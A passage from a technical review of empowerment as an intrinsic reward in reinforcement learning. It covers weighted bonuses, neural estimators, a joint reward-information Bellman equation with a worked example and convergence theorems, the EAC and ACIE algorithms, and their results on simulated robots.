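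*Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (2023) treats such a changing reward as depending on a hidden state. For an empowerment bonus, the hidden state is the estimator's current parameters. According to *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (2020), fitting values to changing bonuses requires more data, and old bonuses persist in the learned values. Adjusting $\beta$ during training has a delayed effect for the same reason.

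Algorithms that reuse stored experience have another problem, because the stored bonuses come from outdated versions of the estimator. A designer can recompute the bonuses whenever the algorithm draws on old experience, or train the estimator first and then freeze it.

Kobayashi (2026), in *Flexible Empowerment at Reasoning with Extended Best-of-N Sampling*, removes empowerment from the reward, so a soft actor-critic agent learns its values without it. During training, the agent samples several actions from its policy, a learned model scores the one-step influence of each, and the agent favors those with high scores. The designer can change the strength of this preference at any time without waiting for the agent to relearn its values.

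Kobayashi tested the method with eight runs on each of three simulated walking and running tasks. It scored highest with the running robot Cheetah and came second with a two-legged walker, but plain soft actor-critic scored highest with a four-legged robot. Kobayashi did not compare the method with a weighted bonus, so the experiments do not measure how much the delay hurts performance.

### First tests with neural estimates

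*Empowerment-driven Exploration using Mutual Information Estimation* (Kumar, 2018) tested the weighted bonus on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very sparse rewards. The agent was a deep Q-network (DQN), which learns a value for each of 18 joystick actions. One additional network predicted the next state, and another estimated the mutual information by learning to distinguish real pairs of actions and next states from mismatched ones. Both used a 64-number summary of the screen. Kumar set $\beta$ to 0.1 and clipped the game's rewards to between −1 and 1. The agent with the bonus consistently left the first room and collected rewards, while the agent without it collected none.

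Kumar defines empowerment as a maximum, but the bonus is one-step information under the current policy. Once a DQN's random exploration has declined, it mostly takes the action with the highest value. Actions can't convey more information than their own uncertainty, so the true information must then be small, and it is unclear what drove the agent out of the room. Kumar tested the bonus in only one game, always alongside the game's reward, and didn't compare it with other kinds of bonus, so another varying bonus might have worked as well.

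In the same year, Magrans de Abril and Kanai (2018), in *A unified strategy for implementing curiosity and empowerment driven reinforcement learning*, used one model of the world for two rewards. The model $f(s,a)$ predicts where an action leads. Their curiosity reward is its prediction error minus $\alpha$ times the error of a second model, which also knows the agent's next action. Their substitute for empowerment is

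$$\hat{E}(s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\lVert \bar{s}' - f(s,a_i)\big\rVert - \big\lVert s' - f(s,\pi(s))\big\rVert,$$

where the $a_i$ are random actions and $\bar{s}'$ is the average of their predicted results. It is high where random actions lead to widely scattered places and the agent's chosen action has a predictable result.

In a simulated three-room apartment, a curiosity-driven agent collected data to train the model $f$. With $\alpha = 7$ and 90% random actions, the model's mean squared error was 0.55, compared with 0.67 for data from purely random actions. Magrans de Abril and Kanai then held the model fixed and trained a second agent on the empowerment reward alone, and this agent moved to the doors. Because there was no task reward, the experiment does not show whether empowerment helps an agent learn a task faster. Their only ablation varied $\alpha$, a parameter of the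 curiosity reward.

Scatter is also a rough substitute for empowerment. A state that leads to two distant places can score higher than one that leads to many places close together, even though the first offers fewer options. Du and colleagues tested a similar shortcut, the variance of simulated final states, in a grid world where an assistant frees a trapped person by moving blocks. When the assistant counted distinct final states, the person needed an average of 4.8 steps to reach a goal from the center and 5.2 from a corner. When it used the variance instead, the person needed 6.7 and 8.8 steps. The success rate was at least 99% in every case.

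### Empowerment against curiosity

*Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (Massari, Biehl and colleagues, 2021) compares an empowerment bonus with a curiosity bonus. It tests the conjecture that an agent has to model its world accurately in order to control it, so that pursuing empowerment would also make it explore. To compute the empowerment bonus, two networks predict the agent's next observation, but only one receives the action as input. The bonus is the amount by which including the action lowers the prediction loss. Under three assumptions stated in the paper, maximizing this bonus also maximizes the one-step mutual information between action and next observation under the current policy, which is a lower bound on empowerment. The curiosity bonus instead rewards the agent for observations that a network compresses poorly.

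All agents used advantage actor-critic, and the weights $\beta$ ranged from 0.0000125 to 0.0002. The tasks were small grid worlds with a reward of 1 at the end. The table gives the average number of frames, in thousands, before an agent first earned the full reward over its last eight episodes, with standard deviations over ten runs. Massari and colleagues counted a run that never succeeded as ten million frames.

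| Task | No bonus | Curiosity | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross three rooms to a goal | 6,700 ± 4,300 | 330 ± 80 | 670 ± 240 |
| Fetch a key, unlock a door, reach a goal | 2,800 ± 2,600 | 1,200 ± 500 | 2,700 ± 2,900 |
| Find a key, then a ball behind a locked door | 250 ± 70 | 280 ± 60 | 210 ± 40 |

In the three rooms, the empowerment bonus cut the time to a tenth, but curiosity was twice as fast as empowerment. In the task with the key and the goal, empowerment made no measurable difference. In the ball task, it was 16% faster than no bonus (p = 0.041). That is weak evidence, because Massari and colleagues used one-sided tests and chose their direction after looking at the training curves. They tested empowerment without curiosity, but never without the task reward. Since the bonus is a difference between two networks that are still learning, it may respond to unfamiliar situations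 as well as to control.

In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) prove that exact empowerment does not always lead to exploration. In their example, a machine has an alarm that may ring one day. At startup the agent can either inspect the machine or play with a display whose digits respond to buttons. Inspecting reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves the display permanently off. Empowerment is one bit when the active display is about to respond and zero otherwise. An agent that inspects with probability $s$ averages $(1-s)/2$ bits per step, so the agent with the most empowerment never inspects.

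Such an agent learns strictly less than one that inspects, because the inspecting agent already knows how the display behaves and could simulate it. Several count-based and prediction-error rewards fail in the same environment. The proof applies only to agents that have fully optimized these rewards without a task, so an empowerment bonus can still speed up learning on particular tasks, as it did in the three rooms.

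### Curiosity first, then empowerment

Because an untrained robot arm rarely touches an object, an estimator trained on its early data learns little about the states that matter. Dai, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *An Empowerment-based Solution to Robotic Manipulation Tasks with Sparse Rewards*, therefore start with curiosity. Their reward is

$$r_t = R_t + 0.01\,\big(w_t\,\bar{r}^{\,\text{cur}}_t + (1-w_t)\,\bar{r}^{\,\text{emp}}_t\big),$$

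where the bars mark signals normalized with running averages. The curiosity signal is the error in predicting the object's next state. While the average error is below 0.12, $w_t$ is close to 1 and curiosity dominates. Once the arm moves the object often enough to raise the error above 0.12, nearly all the weight shifts to empowerment. Cao and colleagues used the opposite order in their causal-graph method, with empowerment for exploration and curiosity during the task.

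The empowerment signal is the one-step mutual information between the arm's action and the object's next state under the current policy. Leaving out the arm's own state prevents the robot from earning the bonus just by waving its arm. Dai and colleagues tried several estimators and used whichever worked best on each robot. Because the estimators produce values on different scales, a common weight of 0.01 makes sense only after those values are normalized.

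A simulated Fetch robot had to lift a box, a cylinder or a sphere, and a larger robot called PR2 had to lift a box. Without a bonus, the Fetch robot earned almost nothing. In all four tasks, the combined bonus led to higher rewards sooner than curiosity alone or a bonus for disagreement among five prediction models. After long training, however, the disagreement bonus did better on the Fetch box task. The combined bonus had the clearest advantage with the cylinder and the sphere, which roll away easily. Only robots trained with it learned to pick up the cylinder from above without knocking it over first.

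Dai and colleagues compared their combined bonus with hindsight experience replay on a task that required moving an object to a given place. Hindsight experience replay learns from failed attempts by treating the places they reached as goals. It quickly reached a success rate of about 0.5, but none of its ten runs exceeded 0.6. Half of the goals were on the table, where pushing the object is enough. The combined bonus was slower at first, but in three of its ten runs the agent learned to lift the object and succeeded nearly every time.

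The comparison with curiosity alone is an ablation that removes empowerment and keeps the weight of 0.01, and it suggests that empowerment contributed to the lifting results. Dai and colleagues did not test empowerment without curiosity, so how well it would work alone is unknown. They also built a version that reuses stored experience and recomputes the bonuses each time. This version needed much less data to lift the sphere, but the gain comes from reusing experience, not from empowerment.

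### Rewarding a visit instead of a stay

*Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (Garg, Myers and colleagues, 2026) addresses both the moving target and the incentive to stay put. The estimator is trained on recordings of earlier behavior and frozen before the agent starts on the task. It learns 50 skills that lead to future states as easy to tell apart as possible, and measures how much information the choice of skill conveys about the future. Because there are only 50 skills, this measure has a known upper limit of $\ln 50 \approx 3.9$ nats.

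Empowerment estimates for a robot arm show why a plain bonus could hinder a task. Empowerment rises as the gripper approaches a cube and grasps it, then falls while the arm carries the cube, because the gripper has to stay closed. A bonus for the current state's empowerment would discourage the movement that the task requires, and a bonus for gains in empowerment would penalize lifting the cube.

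Garg and colleagues instead train a network $B(s,a)$ to predict the highest empowerment reached anywhere in the attempt, before or after the action. The policy then maximizes the sum of a score for reaching the goal, $\beta B(s,a)$, and a term that rewards varied actions. In the building, a robot that crosses the hall once on its way to the dock gets the same training label, 2.32 bits, as one that stays in the hall. But if every attempt starts on open floor, the label is always 2.32 bits, so the bonus doesn't help the policy choose between actions.

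Garg and colleagues tested an empowerment bonus on nine combinations of task and recorded data, with five runs each. The tasks included a four-legged robot in a maze, the same robot pushing a ball, and an arm moving a cube. The bonus led to faster learning and better performance in five of the nine combinations and did no harm in the others. The baseline agent received the same recordings, so the improvement does not come from extra data. The empowerment bonus also helped on the cube task and in two mazes when they combined it with a curiosity bonus.

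Garg and colleagues tried weights of 3, 10 and 30. These are not comparable with the 0.01 used by Dai and colleagues, because $B$ enters the policy's objective directly and does not accumulate from step to step. For the cube, 10 worked best and 3 barely helped; in the maze with the four-legged robot, all three weights improved on the baseline. Garg and colleagues reduced the weight to zero over the first half of training. They reported the best setting for each task, which favors the bonus because the baseline has no weight to tune. Their ablations vary the weight and two settings of the estimator but include no run with a plain empowerment bonus, so they do not test whether rewarding the highest value in an attempt helps.

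## Optimizing reward and empowerment in a single Bellman equation

Leibfried and colleagues put the task reward and empowerment into one Bellman equation, so a single policy has to trade one off against the other. By contrast, with a weighted bonus, one part of the program estimates empowerment and another learns from the estimate. The researchers prove that their equation has a unique solution and show how to compute it in a small, known environment. In robot simulations, algorithms based on the equation often learned faster at the start of training, but they had no consistent advantage over soft actor-critic (SAC), which adds a reward for random behavior rather than empowerment.

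### The joint objective

The agent chooses its policy to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\left(\alpha R(s_t,a_t) + \beta\log\frac{p(a_t\mid s_{t+1},s_t)}{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}\right)\right].$$

The weight $\alpha$ applies to the task reward and $\beta$ to information. Doubling both leaves the best policy unchanged, so the ratio $\beta/\alpha$ corresponds to the bonus weight of the previous section. The term $p(a \mid s',s)$ is the *inverse dynamics model*, the probability that the agent took action $a$ given the states before and after it. By Bayes' rule, the logarithm equals the on-policy bonus described earlier, and its average is the one-step mutual information under the current policy.

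The combined reward for an action depends partly on how often the agent takes it, as it did for the robot leaving the dead end. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the same action with the same result always earns the same reward. The agent therefore cannot score each action once and pick the best. The best policy usually mixes several actions, whereas an ordinary Markov decision process always has a best policy that picks one action in each state.

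The objective adds up one-step information instead of using a longer horizon. This keeps the policy simple, because the agent never has to choose a whole sequence of actions in advance, and it makes a Bellman equation possible. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) points out that multi-step empowerment has no such recursion, because each state is a separate optimization problem that doesn't use the values of neighboring states.

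The sum of one-step information differs from empowerment over several steps. In a deterministic world without discounting, the largest possible sum over $n$ steps is the logarithm of the number of routes the agent can take, while $n$-step empowerment is the logarithm of the number of places where it can end up. On open floor, the robot has 25 two-step routes but can reach only 13 cells, so the sum is 4.64 bits and two-step empowerment is 3.70 bits. Moving back and forth between the same cells keeps adding to the sum, even though the robot reaches no new cells.

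Leibfried and colleagues argue from their grid-world maps that the sum still captures the original idea, since it is high where many states are within reach and low near corners and dead ends. One of the paper's conference reviewers asked how much is lost by the restriction to one step. The grid-world experiments don't show this because they include no comparison with a longer horizon.

### A decision worked by hand

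Suppose an agent chooses once among three actions, and nothing that happens afterwards matters ($\gamma = 0$). Action 1 leads to state A and earns a reward of 1. Actions 2 and 3 lead to state B and earn nothing. Both weights are 1, and information is measured in nats.

Let $p$ be the probability of action 1. Since each action has one certain result, the information equals the entropy of the next state, and the objective is

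$$J(p) = p - p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

The derivative of the objective, $1 + \ln\frac{1-p}{p}$, is zero at $p = e/(1+e) = 0.731$. The objective there equals $\ln(1+e) = 1.313$, the sum of 0.731 in average task reward and 0.582 nats of information.

An entropy bonus, such as the one in SAC, rewards randomness in the choice of action regardless of the action's effect. The best probabilities are then proportional to the exponentials of the actions' rewards, which are $e$, 1 and 1. Action 1 has probability $e/(e+2) = 0.576$, and the value is $\ln(e+2) = 1.551$.

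| What the agent maximizes | Probability of action 1 | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 1 | 1 |
| Information | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| Task reward and information | 0.731 | 1.313 |
| Task reward and entropy | 0.576 | 1.551 |

The value in the last row is higher only because the entropy bonus also counts the choice between actions 2 and 3, which doesn't affect the result. This choice contributes 0.294 of the 0.975 nats of entropy. If ten actions led to state B instead of two, the agent with the entropy bonus would choose action 1 21% of the time, while the agent with the joint objective would still choose it 73% of the time.

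Always choosing action 1 would earn the most task reward, but it isn't optimal under either combined objective. Reducing the weight on information, $\beta$, brings the optimal policy for the joint objective close to it, since that policy chooses action 1 with probability $1/(1+e^{-\alpha/\beta})$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the agent chooses one of the other actions about once in 22,000 decisions.

### The Bellman operator and its two loops

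To solve the problem for many steps, Leibfried and colleagues replace the true inverse dynamics model with a free variable $q$ and maximize over it as well. Their Bellman operator $B$ turns one set of state values $V$ into a better one:

$$BV(s) = \max_{\pi,\,q}\; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[\alpha R(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\beta\log\frac{q(a\mid s',s)}{\pi(a\mid s)} + \gamma V(s')\right]\right]$$

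This works because an incorrect $q$ can only lower the information term. For any policy, the best $q$ is the true inverse dynamics model, so maximizing over $q$ finds this model.

An inner loop carries out the maximization. It extends the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm and alternates two updates:

1. Compute $q(a \mid s',s)$ from the current policy by Bayes' rule, exactly as in the plain algorithm.

2. Update the policy, now taking the task reward and the value of the next state into account:
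$$\pi(a\mid s) \propto \exp\left(\frac{\alpha}{\beta}R(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\log q(a\mid s',s) + \frac{\gamma}{\beta}V(s')\right]\right)$$

In the worked decision, the agent can start by choosing each action one third of the time. If it reaches state A, it must have taken action 1, so $q$ is 1. If it reaches state B, actions 2 and 3 are equally likely, so $q$ is 1/2 for each. The second update gives the three actions weights of $e$, 1/2 and 1/2. Dividing by their sum gives probabilities of 0.731, 0.134 and 0.134, and further rounds don't change these probabilities.

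An outer loop then updates the value of every state and starts the inner loop again:

$$V(s) \leftarrow \beta\log\sum_a \exp\left(\frac{\alpha}{\beta}R(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\log q(a\mid s',s) + \frac{\gamma}{\beta}V(s')\right]\right)$$

The sum of exponentials acts as a soft version of the maximum in Bellman's original equation. If nothing depends on chance and all actions with the same result earn the same reward, the update simplifies to

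$$V(s) \leftarrow \beta\log\sum_{s'}\exp\left(\frac{\alpha R(s,s') + \gamma V(s')}{\beta}\right),$$

where the sum contains each reachable next state once, however many actions lead to it. A duplicate action therefore adds nothing to the value.

The value of the next state also changes how the agent varies its actions. The robot in the dead end leaves half the time when only the next step counts, but more often when the future counts too, since its later actions can convey more information elsewhere. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (Lucas and Precup, 2026) gives an example with two states and two actions. The agent's action determines where it goes next in one state and has no influence in the other. The policy with the most empowerment over time stays in the controllable state with probability 2/3 instead of 1/2. This reduces the information per decision there from 1 bit to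 0.92 bits but keeps the agent in control for longer.

### What the theorems guarantee

Leibfried and colleagues prove that if the task reward is bounded, exactly one set of values $V^*$ satisfies the equation. They also prove that the outer loop reaches it. Starting from zero, the largest error after $i$ sweeps is at most

$$\frac{\gamma^i}{1-\gamma}\,\big(\alpha\max|R| + \beta\log|\mathcal{A}|\big),$$

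where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. The proof relies on discounting. A difference between two sets of values affects the next update only through $\gamma V(s')$, so each sweep shrinks it at least by the factor $\gamma$.

The grid world experiments used 16 × 16 cells, nine actions, a reward of 2 for reaching the goal and $\gamma = 0.95$. If both weights are 1, the bound guarantees an error below 0.01 after 177 sweeps. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the same guarantee requires 1,060 sweeps. The inner loop converges more slowly. If it starts from equal probabilities, its error after $M$ rounds is at most $\beta\log|\mathcal{A}|/M$, so reducing the error tenfold can require ten times as many rounds.

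The total work grows with the number of sweeps, inner rounds and actions, and with the square of the number of states. The guarantee for the outer loop assumes that the inner loop converges fully every time. If each inner loop stops with an error of $\delta$, the final values can be off by as much as $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, or $20\delta$ at $\gamma = 0.95$.

The theorems guarantee unique values but not a unique policy. In the worked decision, the agent can divide the remaining 26.9% probability between actions 2 and 3 in any proportion without changing the value. If the inner loop starts with action 2 three times as likely as action 3, it keeps that ratio.

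The solution is optimal only for the weighted sum of reward and empowerment. If the two conflict, the loops still converge, but to a policy that performs poorly on the task. The theorems also don't imply that an agent learns faster, because the loops require the exact transition probabilities, which a learning agent has to discover first.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) connects empowerment to reward for a machine that helps a person by increasing the influence of that person's actions. It proves that, under certain assumptions and for a sufficiently long horizon, this objective gives a lower bound on the square of the person's average reward. However, like the guarantee by Ji and colleagues described earlier, the result concerns an average over many possible rewards, not one fixed task.

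### Entropy bonuses and other special cases

The Bellman operator contains several existing methods as special cases. Leibfried and colleagues obtain them by changing the weights or by restricting $q$:

| Setting | Resulting method |
|---|---|
| $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0$ | Ordinary value iteration |
| $\alpha=0$, $\beta=1$ | Cumulative one-step empowerment |
| $\alpha=0$, $\beta=1$, $\gamma=0$ | One-step empowerment of each state |
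| $q$ is a fixed reference policy | Soft value iteration, with a penalty for departing from the reference |
| $q$ is uniform over actions | Entropy regularization, as in soft Q-learning and SAC |
| $q$ is the best single action distribution for all states | Mutual-information regularization, in a similar form |

In the last three rows, $q$ does not depend on the next state. The average of $\log(q/\pi)$ is then never positive, so the term penalizes the policy for departing from $q$. It becomes a bonus for influence only when $q$ predicts the action from the next state.

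With a uniform $q$, the term equals the entropy bonus minus a constant, $\log|\mathcal{A}|$. In a task that never ends, subtracting a constant at every step doesn't change the best policy. If episodes can end, the entropy bonus alone favors longer ones, while subtracting the constant favors shorter ones.

*Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (Rosas, Hyland and Polani, 2026) derives the soft Bellman equation from general conditions under which a decision problem splits into single steps. It shows that replacing the maximum over actions with a soft maximum has the same effect as subtracting a penalty for departing from a reference policy. While $q$ is fixed, the joint objective gives an ordinary soft Bellman equation with $\beta\log q$ as an extra reward. The joint objective differs from entropy regularization only in that the agent must keep updating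 $q$ to match its own policy.

An entropy bonus and an information bonus differ most when many actions have the same effect or when actions have little effect. On a floor where all five actions give the same probabilities of landing in each cell, a robot that picks them equally often earns an entropy bonus of 1.61 nats per step but no information bonus.

Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021), in *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, derived the same information term while studying exploration. They wanted agents to visit varied states, not just take varied actions. The entropy of the next state is the sum of the environment's randomness, which the agent does not control, and the mutual information between action and next state. They dropped the randomness term because it is hard to estimate and undesirable for control.

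In one experiment, Baram and colleagues placed an agent in the lower right corner of a four-room grid and gave it 100 steps to reach a goal in the upper left. They added duplicates of the action that moves the agent right, away from the goal. As the number of duplicates grew, SAC stayed near the start, but MinRed SAC, their variant with the information term, still reached the goal. The experiment is a larger version of the worked decision, and the problem it shows is milder in most environments.

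### Information from states to actions

Mutual-information regularization limits the information that flows in the other direction, from the state to the agent's action. It encourages the agent to behave similarly everywhere unless the task reward justifies a difference. Leibfried and Grau-Moya (2019), in *Mutual-Information Regularization in Markov Decision Processes and Actor-Critic Learning*, show that this version is harder to analyze because its reference distribution is the average of the policy over all states. Changing the policy in one state therefore changes the penalty in every other, so an algorithm cannot update the states one at a time, and the standard proofs of uniqueness and convergence do not apply. In the joint objective, $q$ depends on the current state, so each state has its own maximization.

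Tiomkin and Tishby (2017), in *A Unified Bellman Equation for Causal Information and Value*, had already combined reward and information, but the title can mislead a reader who is looking for empowerment. Their unified equation also concerns information from states to actions, and it treats that information as a cost. The agent minimizes

$$I(\text{states}\to\text{actions}) - \beta\,Q(s,a),$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected task reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\beta$ weights this reward instead of the information. The arrow indicates *directed information*, which counts only the influence of earlier and current states on an action, not that of later ones. The equation describes an agent with good sensors and a slow processor, which needs to know how little information is enough to do the task well.

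Tiomkin and Tishby tested it in a maze with 625 cells, where every step outside the goal gave a reward of $-1$. With $\beta = 0.05$, the agent took a short route through a narrow door. With $\beta = 0.005$, it took a longer route that avoided it, because passing through the door requires precise movements and therefore more information about the agent's position. The agent's need for information peaked at the entrance to the door. An agent that seeks empowerment has no incentive to limit the information it uses.

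The same paper contains a second equation, for information from actions to states, which does correspond to empowerment:

$$I(s) = I(A;S'\mid s) + \mathbb{E}\big[I(S')\big]$$

Its solution uses the same alternating updates as the joint objective with $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 1$, but it includes no task reward. Tiomkin and Tishby applied it to finding the best site for a fire station in a grid city where a fire could break out on any block. In a city without walls, the block with the highest value also had the shortest average distance to all others. With walls, the maps of value and average distance were similar.

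This equation has no discount factor, so in a task that never ends the total can grow without limit. Tiomkin and Tishby show in simulations that their iteration converges, but they do not prove it. Leibfried and colleagues later added the task reward, a discount factor and a proof of convergence.

### Two algorithms with neural networks

The exact method requires a table of all states and known transition probabilities. For larger problems, Leibfried and colleagues developed two algorithms that learn from recorded experience. *Empowered actor-critic* (EAC) uses one policy for both parts of the objective. It needs an estimate of the information term for a state and an action:

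$$f(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim \hat P}\big[\log \hat p(a\mid s',s)\big] - \log\pi(a\mid s)$$

Here $\hat P$ is a learned model of the environment and $\hat p$ is a learned inverse dynamics model. After every step in the environment, the algorithm draws a batch of recorded transitions $(s,a,r,s')$ and makes one small update to each of its networks:

1. The action-value network learns to predict the task reward plus the value of the next state, by minimizing $\big(Q(s,a) - \alpha r - \gamma V(s')\big)^2$.
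2. The state-value network learns the average action value plus the information bonus, by minimizing $\big(V(s) - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)+\beta f(s,a)]\big)^2$.
3. The policy learns to choose actions that maximize $\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)+\beta f(s,a)]$.
4. The inverse dynamics model learns to recover the action. The algorithm draws a new action from the current policy, predicts its result with the learned model of the environment, and maximizes $\log\hat p(a\mid s',s)$.
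5. The model of the environment learns to predict the recorded next states, by maximizing $\log\hat P(s'\mid s,a)$.

SAC has the same structure, but its bonus is $-\log\pi(a\mid s)$ alone and it needs neither of the last two networks. EAC needs a model of the environment because the information term depends on the current policy, while the recorded actions come from older ones. The model predicts the results of new actions, which keeps the bonus up to date and avoids the problem of stored bonuses described in the previous section. But errors in the model also affect the values and the policy, and a reviewer asked whether this had hurt performance.

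When learning from old data, Baram and colleagues instead keep the recorded next state and multiply its bonus by the ratio of the action's current probability to its probability when the agent took it. Their method needs no model of the environment, but the bonus becomes noisy when the current policy differs greatly from the one that collected the data.

*Actor-critic with intrinsic empowerment* (ACIE) separates seeking information from doing the task. It trains the EAC networks with $\alpha=0$ and $\beta=1$, so their policy pursues only information. This policy never has to act in the environment, because it can learn from the experience of another agent. That agent, which was SAC in the experiments, does the task and receives an additional reward:

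$$r_t = \alpha R(s_t,a_t) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_E}\big[f_E(s_t,a)\big]$$

The subscript $E$ marks the empowerment learner's policy and estimate. The bonus depends on what the empowerment learner would do in the current state, not on the task agent's action, so the task agent can settle on one action and still collect the bonus. If the empowerment learner has finished training, the task agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process. In the experiments the two trained at the same time, so ACIE used a weighted bonus whose estimate kept changing, like Kumar's agent in Montezuma's Revenge.

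The convergence theorems do not apply to either algorithm. The error bound contains the logarithm of the number of actions, which is infinite when a robot can apply any force within a range. If the environment has no noise and every action has a slightly different effect, the action can be inferred exactly from the next state, and the mutual information has no finite limit. The size of the bonus then depends largely on how confident the inverse dynamics network can become. Leibfried and colleagues limited its confidence to stabilize training and capped the absolute value of the ACIE bonus at 20.

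Garg and colleagues later found similar difficulties in other estimators. They compared three existing methods that estimate empowerment from actions. One produced noisy values that showed only rough trends, one failed, and one gave almost unlimited values. A fourth method, based on skills, gave estimates at its upper limit in nearly every state, so it hardly distinguished between states.

### Results on simulated robots

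Leibfried and colleagues tested both algorithms in MuJoCo, a standard physics simulator for robot control. They compared them with three common algorithms, SAC, DDPG and PPO, and ran each experiment ten times. ACIE used SAC to learn the task, so comparing ACIE with SAC shows what the bonus adds.

| Task | Empowered actor-critic (EAC) | SAC with the empowerment bonus (ACIE) |
|---|---|---|
| Three pendulum tasks (balancing and swinging up) | Faster early learning than all baselines | Faster early learning than all baselines |
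| Hopper, a one-legged robot | No clear lead, even over DDPG and PPO | Improved on SAC |
| Ant, a four-legged robot | Much faster early learning | No reported improvement on SAC |
| Humanoid | Ahead of DDPG and PPO | Improved on SAC |
| HalfCheetah and Walker2d, two running and walking robots | Ahead of DDPG and PPO | No reported improvement on SAC |

The clearest benefits came at the start of training, as Leibfried and colleagues had expected. In final performance, EAC was competitive with the baselines but not consistently better than SAC, and the ACIE bonus did not always help. The gains on the harder tasks came from different algorithms, with EAC doing well on Ant and ACIE on Hopper and Humanoid. A designer could not have predicted from the theory which algorithm to use. The main graphs plot the best performance so far, which can hide later declines.

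Reviewers of Leibfried and colleagues' paper found the theory sound but questioned these results. One wrote that empowerment seemed to add little to SAC or even make it worse, but raised their rating of the paper after the reply. Another noticed that SAC scored about 4,000 on HalfCheetah, compared with about 8,000 in its original publication. Leibfried and colleagues attributed the gap to different random seeds and said that other researchers had also failed to reproduce the higher score. They considered the comparison fair because all algorithms had the same seed settings.

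The choice of weights also complicates the comparison. Leibfried and colleagues set $\alpha = 10$ and $\beta = 0.1$ after initial trials on HalfCheetah and one of the pendulum tasks, which were also test tasks. A nat of information was therefore worth 0.01 units of the original task reward. They also multiplied SAC's task reward by 10. If SAC's entropy bonus kept its weight of 1 from the original algorithm, a nat of entropy was worth 0.1 units, ten times as much. In that case, differences between EAC and SAC could come from the weight of the bonus as well as its type.

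Leibfried and colleagues attribute the mixed results to a possible conflict between task reward and empowerment. Such a conflict can be seen in one of their grid worlds, where reaching the goal ends the attempt and the robot's moves go as intended only 20% of the time. With empowerment alone, the highest values are in the middle of the two rooms and at the door between them. The goal has a low value, like the dock in the dead end. But they did not measure such a conflict in the robot tasks, so model errors or an unsuitable weight could also explain the results.

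Leibfried and Grau-Moya used the same simulator, again with ten runs per task, to test mutual-information regularization, which doesn't use empowerment. Their algorithm outperformed SAC consistently on the simpler robots and clearly on Ant, but not on every complex robot. Gains over SAC on a few tasks are therefore weak evidence that empowerment in particular helps.

### Sparse rewards and later extensions

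The standard MuJoCo tasks reward a robot for nearly every bit of forward movement, so an agent gets useful feedback from the start. Empowerment should help more when that feedback is missing. Baram and colleagues tested their information term on the standard tasks and on sparse versions, where the robot earned nothing until it had covered a minimum distance and the usual reward after that. MinRed SAC improved significantly on SAC in the sparse versions but made little difference in the standard ones.

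This comparison suggests that the original experiments may have used tasks with little room for improvement. It supports the information part of the joint objective more directly than the EAC results do, because the main change from SAC is replacing entropy with information. It does not show that the robots learned faster by seeking states with many options, since avoiding redundant actions could be enough to explain the faster learning.

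Baram and colleagues also tested the idea on Atari games, where they let the agent choose among all sequences of two joystick actions. Many of these sequences have the same result. A standard deep Q-network often gained nothing from the larger set of actions, while a version that grouped equivalent sequences performed at least as well, and much better in some games. This version uses the inverse dynamics model to find actions that would have had the same result and records them as additional experience, without adding a bonus to the reward.

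Cao and colleagues' causal method, described earlier, also replaces SAC's entropy bonus with an information term, and its benefits on simulated robots were similarly uneven.

Lucas and Precup extended the theory to *plasticity*, the information that flows from what an agent observes to what it does next. They were motivated by the idea that an agent that keeps learning throughout its life needs enough empowerment to affect the world and enough plasticity to respond to it. They derived a Bellman equation modelled on that of Leibfried and colleagues and proved that it also has a unique solution.

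The most plastic policy picks a definite action for each observation, because any additional randomness would weaken the link between observations and actions, while the most empowered policy has to vary its actions. The most plastic policy is also harder to find than the most empowered one, since the algorithm must choose actions for all possible next states together. Three actions and ten possible next states already give 59,049 combinations, which Lucas and Precup reduce with dynamic programming.

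In one of Lucas and Precup's tests, an agent could cross a bridge into either a room where its actions worked reliably or one where every action led to a random cell. The agent that maximized plasticity went to the random room, where it had many surprises to respond to but no control. In the two-state example, the policy that maximized plasticity reached 0.92 bits of plasticity and zero empowerment. Lucas and Precup left out the task reward to study plasticity alone, and they propose an agent that balances plasticity, empowerment and reward as future work.

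## Keeping as much empowerment as a required level of task performance allows

When empowerment is added to the task reward as a weighted bonus, the designer finds out only after training how much the chosen weight has reduced task performance. In *Goal-Directed Empowerment* (Catenacci Volpi and Polani, 2020), the designer instead first sets a minimum expected task value, and the agent keeps as much empowerment as that minimum allows. The method is meant to prepare agents for unexpected changes of goal, not to speed up learning, so the agent plans with a model it already has.

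### The constrained problem

Let $a^n$ be a sequence of $n$ actions, and let $Q(s,a^n)$ be the expected return if the agent carries out that sequence from state $s$ and acts optimally afterwards. *Goal-directed empowerment* is

$$\bar{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a^n\mid s)} I(A^n;\,S_{t+n}\mid S_t=s) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[Q(s,A^n)\big] \ge \bar{Q}_s.$$

Without the constraint, the problem reduces to ordinary empowerment. The floor $\bar{Q}_s$ rules out action distributions whose average task value falls below it, so the agent can include some poor sequences if better ones make up for them. Each state needs its own floor, because a cell far from the goal can never have as high a value as one next to the goal. If the floor is higher than the optimal value $V^*(s)$, the problem has no solution.

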